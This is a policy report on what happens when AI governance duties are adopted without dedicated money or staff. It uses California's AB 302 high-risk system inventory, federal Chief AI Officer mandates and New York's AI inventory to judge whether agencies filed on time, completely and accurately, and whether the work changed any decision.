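# What happens to AI governance commitments adopted without dedicated budget or staff

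## What a cost-neutral AI commitment is, and when it counts as kept

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) was the state's first inventory of software that helps officials make serious decisions about people. Of 204 state agencies, 198 answered the department's survey, and none declared such a system. One of the 198, the corrections department, had scored prisoners with an assessment tool called COMPAS since 2016 or earlier, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

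AI governance commitments are rules and promises by which an organisation undertakes to oversee its own use of artificial intelligence, by listing its systems, studying their risks, submitting them for review or opening them to an auditor. States, cities, federal agencies and companies have adopted many of them in statutes, executive orders, ordinances and published principles, often assuming that existing staff will do the work. A commitment adopted with no new money or posts is cost-neutral. The question is which parts of it people carry out, which parts they leave out, and whether the missing budget has much to do with it. The difference between what a policy requires and what people do is called the implementation gap.

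California's report reached the legislature, but the list in it was wrong. A simple yes or no on whether the state kept its commitment would be misleading, so the terms need careful definition.

### The work each commitment creates

Most of these duties begin with deciding which systems they cover. California Government Code *Section 11546.45.5* (2024) defines an automated decision system as a computational process that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and that assists or replaces human discretion in a way that materially affects people. The definition excludes spam filters, calculators and plain databases. A system is high-risk when the decisions it makes or assists have legal or similarly serious effects, including those on access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

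Federal agencies use the term "high-impact" instead of "high-risk." The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the White House memo that governs federal agencies' use of AI, applies the term only to AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. This test is narrower than California's, since a score that only assists an official could be high-risk in California without being high-impact under the memo. The memo also lists uses, including recidivism assessment, that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless an official explains in writing why a particular use is not.

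An AI inventory is an organisation's list of the AI systems it uses, and it is often published. Each department's technology staff first have to find the systems, including any that came as part of a larger software purchase, decide which ones meet the definition, and describe them. California's statute requires a description of the decision each system supports, the alternatives, any research on how well it works, the data it uses and the safeguards around it. Central staff also have to write instructions and chase replies; the California Department of Technology sent weekly reminders.

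Inventories commonly rely on self-reporting, with no independent check on what each agency declares. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes a partial remedy used in the second round of the state's survey, in which the department interviewed the agencies that had declared a system. Such interviews can catch an agency that declared too much, but not one that wrongly reported having no systems.

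An impact assessment is a written study of a system's likely harms and safeguards, usually due before use, and it takes far more effort per system than an inventory entry. The federal version has seven parts:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit
- the quality of its data and the capability of the model
- its potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- a schedule for reassessment
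- costs and savings
- the findings of an independent reviewer
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

The office that wants the system will probably write most of this, but it needs help from lawyers, privacy staff and often the vendor. The reviewer must work at the agency and must have had no part in developing the system. A small agency may have very few people who qualify.

A review board must examine a technology and advise on it or approve it. Its members give their time, and staff have to prepare a file on each technology before the members can usefully discuss it. An audit is an examination of a system by someone independent of the people who run it, usually against a stated measure such as accuracy or error rates for different groups. It requires a fee if the auditor comes from outside, and time from the employees who extract the data and respond to the findings. Audits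 and assessments go out of date when a system changes, so a duty that looks like a one-off at adoption can become a recurring one.

### How a public body pays for work

Before a legislature or council votes, budget analysts may write a fiscal note, the official estimate of what a bill or ordinance will cost. The legislature can then make an appropriation, which is money formally set aside for a purpose. The appropriation pays for a contract or for a post, meaning a job the organisation can hire someone to fill. Analysts count labour in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, or the same hours split among several people, so two employees who each give one day a week supply 0.4 FTE.

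Analysts sometimes assume that existing staff can do the new work alongside their current jobs. The work is then an absorbed cost, which may appear in the fiscal note as zero. Companies have no fiscal notes or appropriations, but an approved budget line and headcount serve the same purpose.

A duty is unfunded when the evidence shows that a body adopted it with no new money or posts. It is partly funded when new money or posts cover some of the work, as when a city pays for a coordinator to compile an inventory but leaves departments to write assessments in their spare hours. It is funded when the new resources match the estimated work. A statute that provides no money does not prove that a duty is unfunded, because legislatures usually appropriate in separate budget acts. California's code section, for example, sets deadlines and lists required contents but provides no money, so the statute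 alone doesn't show whether the state's inventory is funded.

The federal memo shows how a policy can assume cost neutrality without saying so. The Office of Management and Budget told agencies to allocate "appropriate resources" to the new duties and to rely on existing tools and processes wherever possible. It also let them use an existing board as their AI governance board and name an existing official as Chief AI Officer. An official who adds AI governance duties to an existing full-time job is called a dual-hatted officer.

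Most federal Chief AI Officers also hold another senior role. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun et al., 2025) examined 266 agencies under an earlier version of the memo and found 80 that had publicly named an officer, 71 of whom had a second senior role. Officers told the researchers that combining the roles was practical given tight deadlines and limited budgets, and some thought a small agency might not have enough AI work for a full-time job. Others, in larger agencies, saw benefits in a dedicated role because inquiries from Congress, oversight bodies and the press can strain someone with two jobs.

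Funding was also uneven. Wang and colleagues found that 94 of the 266 agencies discussed AI in their budget requests for fiscal year 2025, and 60 gave it its own line. Twenty asked for full-time-equivalent positions to support the Chief AI Officer, and those outside the Defense Department asked for between one and nine each. Agencies do not always get what they request. The Commerce Department called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement in its compliance plan. By that account, Commerce's duties count as largely unfunded, while an agency that received some of the positions it asked for would count as partly funded.

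### Four tests

An organisation can do some of what it promised, and do it badly or to no effect. Four tests separate the possibilities:

1. The organisation filed something on time.
2. What it filed was complete: it covered every system and every required question.
3. What it filed was accurate.
4. The work changed a decision, for instance by stopping a purchase, delaying it or adding a safeguard.

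Suppose the council of a hypothetical county with twelve departments passes an ordinance on high-risk AI systems. Each department must list its systems and their safeguards by 1 March, and review each system before its contract is renewed. The fiscal note puts the cost at zero because the county's technology officer will absorb the work. All twelve departments submit their lists by 1 March, so the county meets the first requirement.

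Ten of the forms read "none". The other two name one system each and leave the safeguards column empty, so the county fails the second test. One of the ten is from the housing office, where a vendor's software ranks families on the waiting list. The clerk who filled in the form thought of the software as a database, so the county also fails the third test. It fails the fourth in May, when it renews the contracts for all three systems without a review because nobody has told the purchasing office that the list exists.

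Suppose that checking the forms properly would have taken two days in each department, and reviewing the three systems fifteen days each. That is 24 plus 45, or 69 working days, which is about 0.3 FTE at 220 working days a year. The fiscal note would then have understated the staff time needed by that amount, and the error went unnoticed because all the forms came in.

Real commitments have failed each of these tests. The first is the easiest for outsiders to check because it needs only a deadline and a publication date. Wang and colleagues found that the 24 largest federal agencies all published their required compliance plans, five of them a few weeks late. To check the second, outsiders also need the list of required questions. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares three years of federal inventories. For 102 of the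 high-impact systems already in use in 2025, about 45 percent, the agency left the description of potential impacts blank. The paper also cites a Government Accountability Office review in which 15 of 20 inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data, a figure that doesn't separate failures of the second test from failures of the third.

An agency can file a complete document without its contents being accurate. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, found that the Energy Department's plan on regulating AI said "None" in every section. The plan was complete, but that doesn't show whether its answers were true. The Department of Housing and Urban Development published an inventory declaring no AI, although an earlier survey of federal agencies had identified at least one use there. Lawrence and colleagues correctly counted the department as compliant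 when they measured publication and as non-compliant when they compared inventories with known uses.

As the housing case suggests, checking accuracy requires a second source. CalMatters (2025) could question California's empty list only because some of the state's algorithms were already public knowledge. Without such public information, outsiders usually have to take a report of "none" on trust.

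The fourth test is the hardest to apply, and it can be unfair, because an honest review may do its job and leave a sound system unchanged. The test makes more sense for a body's record over many decisions than for a single decision. If years of reviews have never altered, delayed or stopped anything, the reviews may be a formality. The test also goes beyond what some policies require. California's statute requires an inventory and a report, and a state agency could comply fully without changing any decision, even though the California Department of Technology describes the inventory as a way to help agencies reduce discriminatory effects. Wang and colleagues warn of "compliance theater" in federal agencies, a popular name for what scholars call symbolic compliance.

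A change in a system does not prove that governance work caused it, either. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security retired Hurricane Score, a scoring tool its staff had used in case management, after describing the tool's risks differently in its 2024 and 2025 inventories. Das and colleagues report no reason for the retirement, so it can't be credited to the inventory.

### Limits of the evidence

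Nearly everything researchers know about these commitments comes from public documents. Lawrence and colleagues tracked 45 legal requirements in two executive orders and a statute, and for 26 of them they could not confirm whether the government had acted. Wang and colleagues think the true share of agencies with a Chief AI Officer is probably much higher than the 30 percent they could see, because some agencies may have reported their appointments to the White House but not to the public. They also say they measured formal compliance and could not assess effectiveness, which limits them mostly to the first two tests. Das and colleagues relied on the agencies' own accounts and did not observe their practices.

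A missing document is weak evidence that no one did the work. In late 2022, Lawrence and colleagues looked for AI inventories from 220 agencies and sub-agencies and found none for 168, but the rules did not say whether an agency without AI had to file anything. They therefore narrowed the count to 49 bodies with a documented AI use and found no inventory for 23 of them, or 47 percent, which is better evidence of a gap. Even those 23 could have kept internal lists without posting them.

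Blanks inside a published document are just as hard to interpret. Das and colleagues show that an answer can disappear from the federal inventory because the White House dropped the question, the agency moved the system into an exempt category, the agency left the space empty, or the system itself changed. All four cases look the same in the latest release. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the 102 blanks on potential impacts. After an April 2026 deadline, it completed most of its outstanding risk-management answers and moved the remaining systems to categories that no longer required them. Someone who read only the 2025 file would record as a failure what was partly lateness and partly reclassification.

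The evidence is weakest on money. Work absorbed by existing staff seldom shows up in a budget, so an agency with no budget line for AI may still have spent a good deal of staff time on AI governance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their budget figures would miss this time. Few studies compare funded and unfunded bodies that have the same duty. Wang's team recorded budget requests and compliance plans for the same agencies but did not test whether the agencies that asked for money did better.

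Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. All 24 of the largest agencies published their plans, compared with six of the eleven other large independent agencies, and 15 of the 24 had asked for money for their Chief AI Officer. But the 24 also have more staff, and the White House has more authority over their financial management. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the gaps they found to low capacity and vague rules, and they do not rule out that agencies put less effort into orders they expected a later president to drop. When an unfunded duty goes undone, lack of money is a plausible cause, but the gap alone does not prove it.

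## How AI policies are passed without new money

A legislature usually decides whether to create a duty and whether to fund it at different times and in different documents. A bill with a published cost of several million dollars can pass without funding, because the money depends on a budget that other people write months later. California adopted its AI inventory law, Assembly Bill (AB) 302 of 2023, this way.

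### From the first estimate to the budget

The agency that would carry out a bill normally produces the first cost estimate by working out what posts and contracts it would need. Legislative analysts put this estimate into a fiscal note or, in California, into the appropriations committee's published analysis. The analysts have few ways to check it, so the agency's interests matter. An agency that dislikes the bill or wants more staff has a reason to estimate high, while one that wants the bill to pass has a reason to estimate low.

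The note may instead treat the work as an absorbed cost. Analysts for the Colorado legislature did this for a law on the state's ageing technology, which is not an AI law. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Mitigate Future State Technology Debt* (2024), the law "minimally increases state workload" in its first year and requires no appropriation. Nobody has to show afterwards that existing staff had time for the work.

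An appropriations committee then considers the bill's cost. In California, the committees of both houses hold expensive bills in a suspense file and decide on them later. CalMatters reported in 2025 that about two-thirds of the bills in the file reach a floor vote, with little public debate, and that some critics call the process undemocratic. The duty becomes law once both houses pass the bill and the governor signs it.

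The budget follows a separate calendar. California's governor proposes a budget in January and revises it in May, budget subcommittees review the items, and the fiscal year begins on 1 July. City councils work in much the same order. City staff provide a cost statement before the vote, and the annual budget comes afterwards.

### AB 302

Assembly member Chris Ward introduced AB 302 in January 2023, with the Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group, as its sponsor. CalMatters' *AB 302* (2023) reproduces the bill's versions and committee analyses. The first version called for a single report from the California Department of Technology. An amendment in March made the report annual before the Assembly's analysts estimated the bill's cost.

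In April the department said it would need a one-time $1.24 million for five contracted vendors and $2.04 million a year, of which $1.37 million was for five full-time staff and $672,000 for four vendors. It said it could not estimate other agencies' costs because nobody tracked these systems centrally.

| Date | Step | Money for the Department of Technology |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Assembly appropriations analysis | $1.24 million once, $2.04 million a year |
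| September 2023 | Senate appropriations addendum | $3.28 million once, $2.04 million a year |
| October 2023 | Governor signs the bill | None attached |
| May 2024 | Governor's revised budget | $588,000, for 2024-25 only |

The estimate was fairly crude. In May 2023 the Assembly committee removed the University of California, the courts, the Legislature and most appointed boards from the bill, but the figures did not change. That suggests most of the cost was a central team that the department would need regardless of how many agencies it surveyed. In September the Senate committee added the Board of Parole Hearings, and the one-time cost rose to $3.28 million. One more board can't plausibly have added $2 million. The new figure is exactly the sum of the two earlier ones, so it is probably the first-year total mislabeled as a one-time cost.

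The Senate's analysts also had to guess what the other agencies would spend on finding and describing their systems, and they expected a total in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Their one example was the Department of Insurance, which expected to spend $36,000 in the first year and $14,000 a year after that. The Department of Technology eventually surveyed 204 agencies. If each had needed $36,000, the total would have passed $7 million. The analysts did say that needs would vary, but their estimate holds only if most agencies had almost nothing to do.

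Nobody registered opposition to the bill. It spent time on the suspense file in both houses, then passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 80 to 0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA AB302* (2023). The Senate's floor analysis gives the $3.28 million estimate but lists "Appropriation: No".

Seven months after the governor signed the bill, his budget office, the California Department of Finance, requested $588,000 for the inventory in 2024-25 in a letter titled *Amendments to Budget Bill Items 7502-001-0001 and 7502-001-9730* (2024). The letter swaps two descriptions, listing the $588,000 for local governments' email domains and a smaller item of $147,000 a year for the inventory. The Assembly Budget Committee's agenda (2024) lists them correctly.

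The $588,000 request was about 18 percent of the first-year estimate. It would pay for roughly two people for a year, at the department's figure of $274,000 each. The agenda lists no posts for the inventory and no money after the first year, although the law requires annual reports until 2029. The inventory was also due on 1 September, only two months after the fiscal year began on 1 July 2024.

The Assembly Budget Committee's *Actions Taken 2024-25 Assembly Budget* lists the governor's $588,000 request for adoption. The list predates the final budget agreement between the two houses and the governor, so it shows only that the Assembly was ready to accept that amount. This suggests AB 302 was partly funded. The request does not include money for other agencies' time, which they had to cover from their existing budgets unless they obtained funding separately.

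California was short of money that spring. The Department of Finance opened its letter by citing lower revenue projections, and the same budget plan proposed to eliminate about 10,000 state positions from 2025-26. In a budget hearing transcribed by CalMatters, the Department of Technology's chief administrative officer said the department had given up 41 positions in two rounds of cuts. Only three were paid from the General Fund, which was also meant to pay for the inventory, so the cuts are weak evidence of who was left to do that work.

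The same agenda proposes ongoing funding for another 2023 law, the California Delete Act, which lets people ask data brokers to erase their personal information. It would get $901,000 and three posts in the first year, then $608,000 a year. That money comes from the Data Brokers' Registry Fund, so it did not have to compete with other General Fund spending in a bad year. This is one comparison between two quite different laws, but the separate source of revenue is a plausible reason why the inventory got only a single year's money.

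### The bills with higher price tags

Other California proposals on AI stopped at the appropriations stage. The committee analyses of AB 302 list six between 2019 and 2023:

- Two would have set up a working group or commission on AI.
- One would have required a state strategic plan for AI.
- One would have made agencies consider the risk of biased outcomes when buying high-risk systems.
- Senate Bill (SB) 313 of 2023 would have created an Office of Artificial Intelligence inside the Department of Technology.
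- AB 331 of 2023 would have required impact assessments from those who use automated decision tools.

AB 302, which required a list, survived. The committees may have favored cheap bills, but they did not publish reasons, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether a bill was too expensive or just unpopular. A working group is also cheap, and AB 331 reached well beyond state government, so it may have met opposition for reasons other than its cost to the state.

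Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 331, introduced AB 1018 in 2025. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that its duties went much further than an inventory. For example, developers of automated decision systems already in use would have had to complete an initial impact assessment before 1 January 2027. Public bodies that develop or use such systems would also have had duties, and they sent their estimates to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

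The committee estimated the bill would cost state and local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report*. University of California Health, the university's hospital system, expected more than $40 million in one-time costs and $24 million a year for audits, administration, training and changes to its systems. The State Controller's Office expected more than $1 million a year in new staffing costs. The State Water Resources Control Board estimated its costs were "likely in the millions of dollars per year" and complained that the bill was so vague it could cover Excel workbooks.

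The water board's complaint affects how far these estimates can be trusted. An agency that can't tell which of its tools a bill covers has to make an assumption, and if it runs on spreadsheets, its estimate could be almost anything. Agencies estimating for AB 1018 had reason to assume broad coverage. The analysts of AB 302 assumed that few agencies would have much to report, under a definition that excluded databases and calculators. No one tested either set of estimates against actual work.

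Opponents also objected to the bill's cost. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a letter from a business coalition to the committee five days before its hearing, calls the bill a "cost driver". The coalition meant costs to industry rather than to public agencies, but both were arguments against the bill. The Legislature adjourned in 2025 without enacting AB 1018. Businesses also objected to the bill's breadth, so the cost estimates may have contributed to that outcome without deciding it.

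SB 1248, a narrower bill, also stalled in 2026. It would have restricted how state agencies use automated decisions, including by barring them from denying someone a service solely because of a system's output. It passed its first committee 13 to 0, and labour unions opposed it, according to the California Legislature. CalMatters' *SB 1248* (2026) lists it as held in committee after a hearing on 14 May 2026. Either cost or union opposition could explain why it stalled.

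### How Colorado attaches the money

Colorado's legislature can include a policy's funding in the bill itself. In the Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026), a budget analyst reviewed SB26-189, a bill on the use of automated technology in consequential decisions. The fiscal note of 4 May 2026 had put the required appropriation at $100,403 and 0.8 FTE. On 5 May the analyst cut this to $46,190 and 0.4 FTE, citing new information from the Department of Law, the state attorney general's office. On 6 May the Senate Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment without objection, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2026). The amendment probably added the smaller sum, since the analyst had noted that an amendment to do so was ready.

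A bill enacted on those terms would count as funded because its appropriation matches its estimate, but the estimate is the weak point. The Department of Law more than halved its cost estimate just before the committee's vote. It may have been correcting a mistake, but if the true workload turned out to be 0.8 FTE, the official record would still show a fully funded law.

### Why low estimates are attractive

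A bill with a low cost estimate is easier to pass because it is less likely to go to the suspense file and gives opponents one less argument. If the estimate is high, the sponsor can try to lower it by removing proposed institutions, dropping assessments or giving the work to an existing office instead of a new one. Sponsors rarely say that they made such changes to lower the estimate, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

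However, a $3.28 million estimate did AB 302 no visible harm. In California an estimate does not commit anyone to spend the money. Members could vote for the inventory knowing realistically what it would cost, and leave the Department of Finance to decide the following spring how much of it to fund. A high estimate probably does the most damage when a bill already has opponents, as AB 1018 did.

State estimates also leave out most private costs. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 468 (Becker)* (2025), the California Department of Justice estimated that it could enforce SB 468, a 2025 bill requiring businesses that use high-risk AI to protect personal information, for $600,000 a year or less. That figure doesn't include what businesses would spend to comply. A bill that binds government agencies therefore tends to look more expensive to an appropriations committee than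 one that imposes the same duties only on companies, which gives sponsors a reason to exempt agencies or ask less of them.

Enforcing SB 7, a 2025 California bill on automated systems in employment, against private companies was estimated to cost $600,000 or more. CalMatters reported that the cost of compliance for the state's own agencies was unknown because the state did not know how many such systems it used.

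### The case for passing them anyway

Much of the work is too small to justify a new post. At the Department of Technology's cost per employee, the Insurance Department's $36,000 covers about 29 working days in the first year, and its $14,000 covers about 11 days a year after that. A separate appropriation would take up analysts' time in two branches of government, and an existing employee would still do the work. Absorbing the cost is sensible for an agency with one or two AI systems, provided a manager frees the employee's time.

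This argument is weaker for the central team. *Department of Technology*, a 2024 budget summary from the State of California, shows about 1,100 posts and proposed spending of $1.2 billion. The department had said the job needed five full-time employees as well as contractors. Five people would have been less than half a percent of its staff, and a determined director could perhaps have reassigned them, but the department had no obvious reason to think they were idle.

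Passing the duty first can also be a way to get the money. The Department of Finance cited AB 302 to justify its $588,000 request. If Ward had held the bill back until a budget could fund it in full, he would have run into the 2024 shortfall, and California might have had no inventory law. Advocates who accept an underfunded duty are betting that money will follow once the obligation exists, and after AB 302 some did, for one year.

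Consensus is also easier to reach on a bill that takes no money from existing programmes, because few people have a reason to fight it. AB 302 passed unanimously. But a unanimous vote on those terms is little evidence of how much members would spend on the policy, and those who voted for it have no particular reason to defend its funding later.

There is also a good argument for starting with an inventory. SB 7 shows that analysts can't estimate the cost of rules for state systems until someone has counted the systems, so a cheap list could improve every later estimate, but only if the list is accurate. CalMatters reported that California's agencies declared no high-risk systems in the first year and six in the next. An analyst who relied on the first list would have estimated the cost of impact assessments for state agencies at zero.

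## State and city AI inventories

A central technology office compiles the inventory by sending every department a form based on the legal definition, then publishes the answers, sometimes without checking them. The weak point is usually the departments' judgement, because dozens or hundreds of officials interpret the definition separately and few are told if they misread it.

In California, for example, the survey goes to each agency's chief information officer or an equivalent. An agency must file a return even if it has no high-risk systems, and a separate form for each system if it has several. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives three examples of high-risk systems: a program that recommends approving or denying benefits, one that ranks job applicants, and a statistical model that helps police identify suspects. Officials who need help with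 the statute's wording have to ask their own lawyers.

An agency can finish in minutes if it reports that it has no AI systems, but if it declares one, it has to write a detailed description of the system and may have to defend that description later. The easiest answer is therefore to report none.

New York State and San Francisco drew up different rules:

| | California | New York State | San Francisco |
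|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Systems that help make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | AI that directly affects the public | All AI, except tools used solely for internal administration or cybersecurity |
| Who checks the answers | The Department of Technology interviews agencies that declare a system (second round only) | Nobody independently | The Department of Technology reviews the forms, and the city's Controller reviews compliance every year |
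| Agencies that declare nothing | The state publishes their names | The state does not publish their names | They do not appear in the public data |

### California's empty list

The California Department of Technology emailed its first survey to 204 agencies, with the statutory definition on the entry form and a deadline of 30 August 2024. All 140 executive departments replied, as did 22 of the 24 campuses and offices of California State University. The department named the six agencies that did not reply. Three were a summer arts school, a commission on construction accounting and a historical records board, which the department later described as no longer active. The others were two university campuses and the Secretary of State's office. The law sets no penalty for not replying, and the department planned only to contact the agencies' executives.

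The report came out in January 2025, the month it was due, so California more or less passed the first of the four tests, which was filing on time. The second test, completeness, hardly applies to an agency that answers "no", which has nothing else to fill in. Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, researchers at UCLA and Georgetown, made a public records request for the underlying data. In CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail*, they describe receiving one spreadsheet, with a column headed "Is ADS used" and a "no" for each agency.

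Copeland and Glaberson argued against relying on transparency laws in an opinion piece, but the state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, described the process similarly. "I only know what they report back up to us," he told CalMatters. Asked whether the corrections and employment departments' algorithms qualified, Porat said it was up to the agencies to interpret the law.

The list failed the third test, accuracy. The corrections department answered "no" while it was scoring the vast majority of prisoners with COMPAS. The employment department also answered "no," which might have been true because the survey covered only systems in use within the past year. Over the 2020 holidays, the department paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after software from Thomson Reuters scored applicants for fraud, and about 600,000 of those claims later turned out to be legitimate. In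 2025 it refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the software, saying criminals could exploit the answer.

Neither department has explained its first answer. The answer on unemployment benefits may have been an innocent misreading of the statute, which doesn't name them among its six areas of serious effect. The word "including" before the list means that other areas can count too, but an official in a hurry could easily miss it. That explanation doesn't work for corrections, since criminal justice is one of the six areas.

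An empty list can't pass the fourth test either, because it gives legislators and managers no system to ask about.

### What changed in the second round

California's next survey covered 182 agencies, fewer than before mainly because the Department of Technology now counted California State University as one agency instead of 24. Of those agencies, 175 answered. The department excused the other seven, in most cases because a parent body had already answered for them.

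Department staff also met with the agencies that had declared a system. They asked whether the agency had switched on the automated features, whether the output materially affected particular people and in which area of life, and whether staff acted immediately on a simple output or used a more complex output in a longer review. The last question could lead the department to wrongly excuse some agencies, since the statute covers software that merely assists a decision. But COMPAS stayed on the list even though counselors can override its scores.

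The California Department of Technology ended up with eight systems from four agencies, six of them in use:

| System | Agency | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Scores prisoners' needs to guide their rehabilitation plans | In use |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts whether a person will face a felony arrest within three years of release | In use |
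| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends sanctions for parole violations, and whether to end parole | In use |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | In use |
| Turnitin AI writing detector | California State University | Flags essays that AI may have written | In use |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment | Ranks unemployment claims by fraud risk | In use |
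| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Cannabis Control | Checks whether packaging might appeal to children | In development |
| Customized GPT | California State University | Screened job applications for minimum qualifications | Discontinued |

Six other agencies declared seven more systems, then withdrew them after reassessing them against the statute. Most of the withdrawals look right. One agency had listed its cybersecurity monitoring, and another had listed a camera system whose automated features it had turned off. The transportation department had listed two research tools that make no decisions about individuals. The case for withdrawing the rehabilitation department's "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is less clear. The department explained that the system only compiles data, which the statute excludes, but the public has only one paragraph with which to judge that claim.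 The Department of Technology agreed with every withdrawal.

According to KPBS, the department credits the longer list to its more thorough evaluation, including the meetings. The meetings can explain only part of the increase, because the department held them with agencies that had already declared something. Letting agencies add systems after the deadline may also have helped, but publicity is probably a better explanation. CalMatters had named COMPAS and the employment department's fraud software in 2025, and the two departments responsible for them were among the four that declared systems the next time.

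Lack of money does not explain the difference between the two rounds. AB 302 was partly funded, through a budget request that covered only 2024-25. According to the second report, the university dropped its job-screening tool in October 2025, so at least some of the work on the report took place after that budget year. The Department of Technology did more checking after the funding ended, either by reassigning staff or by finding money elsewhere.

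According to KPBS, though, the second report came out in June 2026, about five months late if the statute's "annually thereafter" means by 1 January each year.

### How good the California entries are

The entries vary a lot in quality. The cannabis regulator tested its image tool on hundreds of pictures and compared the results with its inspectors' judgements. The university acknowledges in its entry for the Turnitin detector that outside studies have found false positives, especially for non-native English speakers. It lists encryption, privacy rules, training and an appeals process as safeguards, but no accuracy measure or bias audit. The COMPAS entry has a heading for bias audits, but the text under it describes ways to limit errors, such as letting staff override a score, and includes no audit. The entry doesn't show whether COMPAS treats racial groups differently, only that the corrections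 department periodically commissions validation studies.

By the second test, the list is partly complete. It is still much more useful than a column of "no" because it includes facts a prisoner's lawyer could use. For example, a prisoner with the highest score on the static risk assessment can't join the state's community reentry programs. A person who wants to appeal an automated score has to go to the county that reported the criminal record, because the corrections department can't change the score itself.

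The second list is also inaccurate, though less so than the first. Copeland and Glaberson name two systems that no agency reported. One is an assessment system that they say has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians. The other predicts risk among patients of Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes. Both seem to belong under health care, though the agencies might argue that the systems' output is too complex or too remote from a decision to count.

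KPBS lists other omissions that are weaker evidence of failure, including Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, and the university's contract for ChatGPT. Neither is designed to score people, so an agency could reasonably leave them out. The law does not cover courts, school districts or local governments.

California also has an inventory that the public can't see. In late 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the Department of Technology to compile a list of high-risk generative AI in the executive branch. When CalMatters asked for the list, the department refused, and its chief information security officer called disclosure an unnecessary security risk. An unpublished list can still help managers, but outsiders can't apply any of the four tests to it.

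On the fourth test, neither report records an agency stopping, delaying or altering a system because of the inventory. The university's discontinued job-screening tool comes closest, but its entry gives no reason.

### New York State

New York's Office of Information Technology Services began collecting returns in March 2025 and published the first list on 30 December that year. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reported that the list included 19 programs from only 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies. The programs range from the Department of State's use of Google Translate on forms to companion robots for lonely older people.

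Dru Rai, the director of the technology office, said of the list of 19 at a budget hearing in February 2026, "I would guess the list is smaller than it should be." According to a disclaimer on the list, the office has not independently validated it, so New York relies on self-reporting without the interviews that California conducts.

Zou compared the list with contract records and public announcements and found several gaps:

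- The Department of Motor Vehicles lists a document checker and a translation tool, but leaves out the facial recognition it has used against fraud since 2010.
- Both the State Police and the homeland security department use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service. Only the homeland security department lists it, and the State Police are missing from the inventory entirely.
- The Office of Children and Family Services is also missing, although it had publicized a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers.
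- At least seven county social services departments have AI chatbots that the list omits.

These failures differ in kind. Onondaga County, one of the seven, said it had not taken part in 2025 but would in the next round. The rules exclude "back-office or purely internal" tools, so an agency could argue that software for training caseworkers doesn't directly affect the public. The State Police said they used Dataminr only for notifications, not for criminal investigations, which might be why they left it out. They did not say whether they had submitted anything.

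Agencies can also ask the technology office to withhold a tool for privacy or safety reasons, which makes New York's list unusually hard to check. The facial recognition system might be missing by mistake, because the Department of Motor Vehicles forgot it or decided it didn't count, or legitimately, because the department declared it and asked for secrecy. The office has not said how many tools it withheld, how many agencies submitted programs, or which agencies have to take part. Publishing the number of withheld tools would not help criminals, and it would let readers judge how much of the gap the exemption explains.

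The central technology office did make the decision for the Division of Criminal Justice Services. According to a division spokesman, the office determined that the division had no product meeting the state's definition of AI. Yet the division runs a grant program that buys police technology for local governments, some of it AI-powered, such as license plate readers, and it doesn't track how recipients use AI. The division's absence from the inventory may be correct under the rules, even though state money pays for a good deal of the AI that residents encounter.

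Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, blames the definition for much of this. She told Zou that one agency could reasonably think an internal tool for ranking permit applications or sorting child welfare cases affects the public, while another could think it doesn't. The state comptroller's auditors had predicted in April 2025 that the inventory would miss some uses.

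New York passed the first test by publishing something. It failed the second and probably the third, though the secrecy exemption leaves some doubt about individual systems. Zou's reporting describes vague guidance and weak training but gives no budget or staffing figures for the inventory, so it is unclear whether the duty was funded or whether lack of money contributed.

One case bears on the fourth test. The list includes Eightfold, a job-matching platform used by the Labor Department, whose maker is being sued over its screening practices. At the February hearing, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who introduced the law behind the inventory, asked Rai how the office was managing risks of that kind. Rai replied that the office was there to help but that the Labor Department was "responsible for taking the risk". The Labor Department says it completed a risk assessment, and it still uses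 the platform. A public list can give a legislator a specific product to ask about, but no official has reported changing anything as a result in this case.

The state has since given agencies more training and documentation, but two of its June 2026 changes to the policy weakened oversight. The reporting duty now covers "state agencies" instead of "state entities", which leaves it unclear whether bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority must report. Some agencies, including the Labor Department, no longer have to carry out risk assessments jointly with the technology office.

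The next list is due on 30 December 2026. Its length will matter less than whether it includes the State Police, the facial recognition system and Onondaga County's chatbot, since an agency could make it longer by adding a dozen translation tools.

### San Francisco's 22 questions

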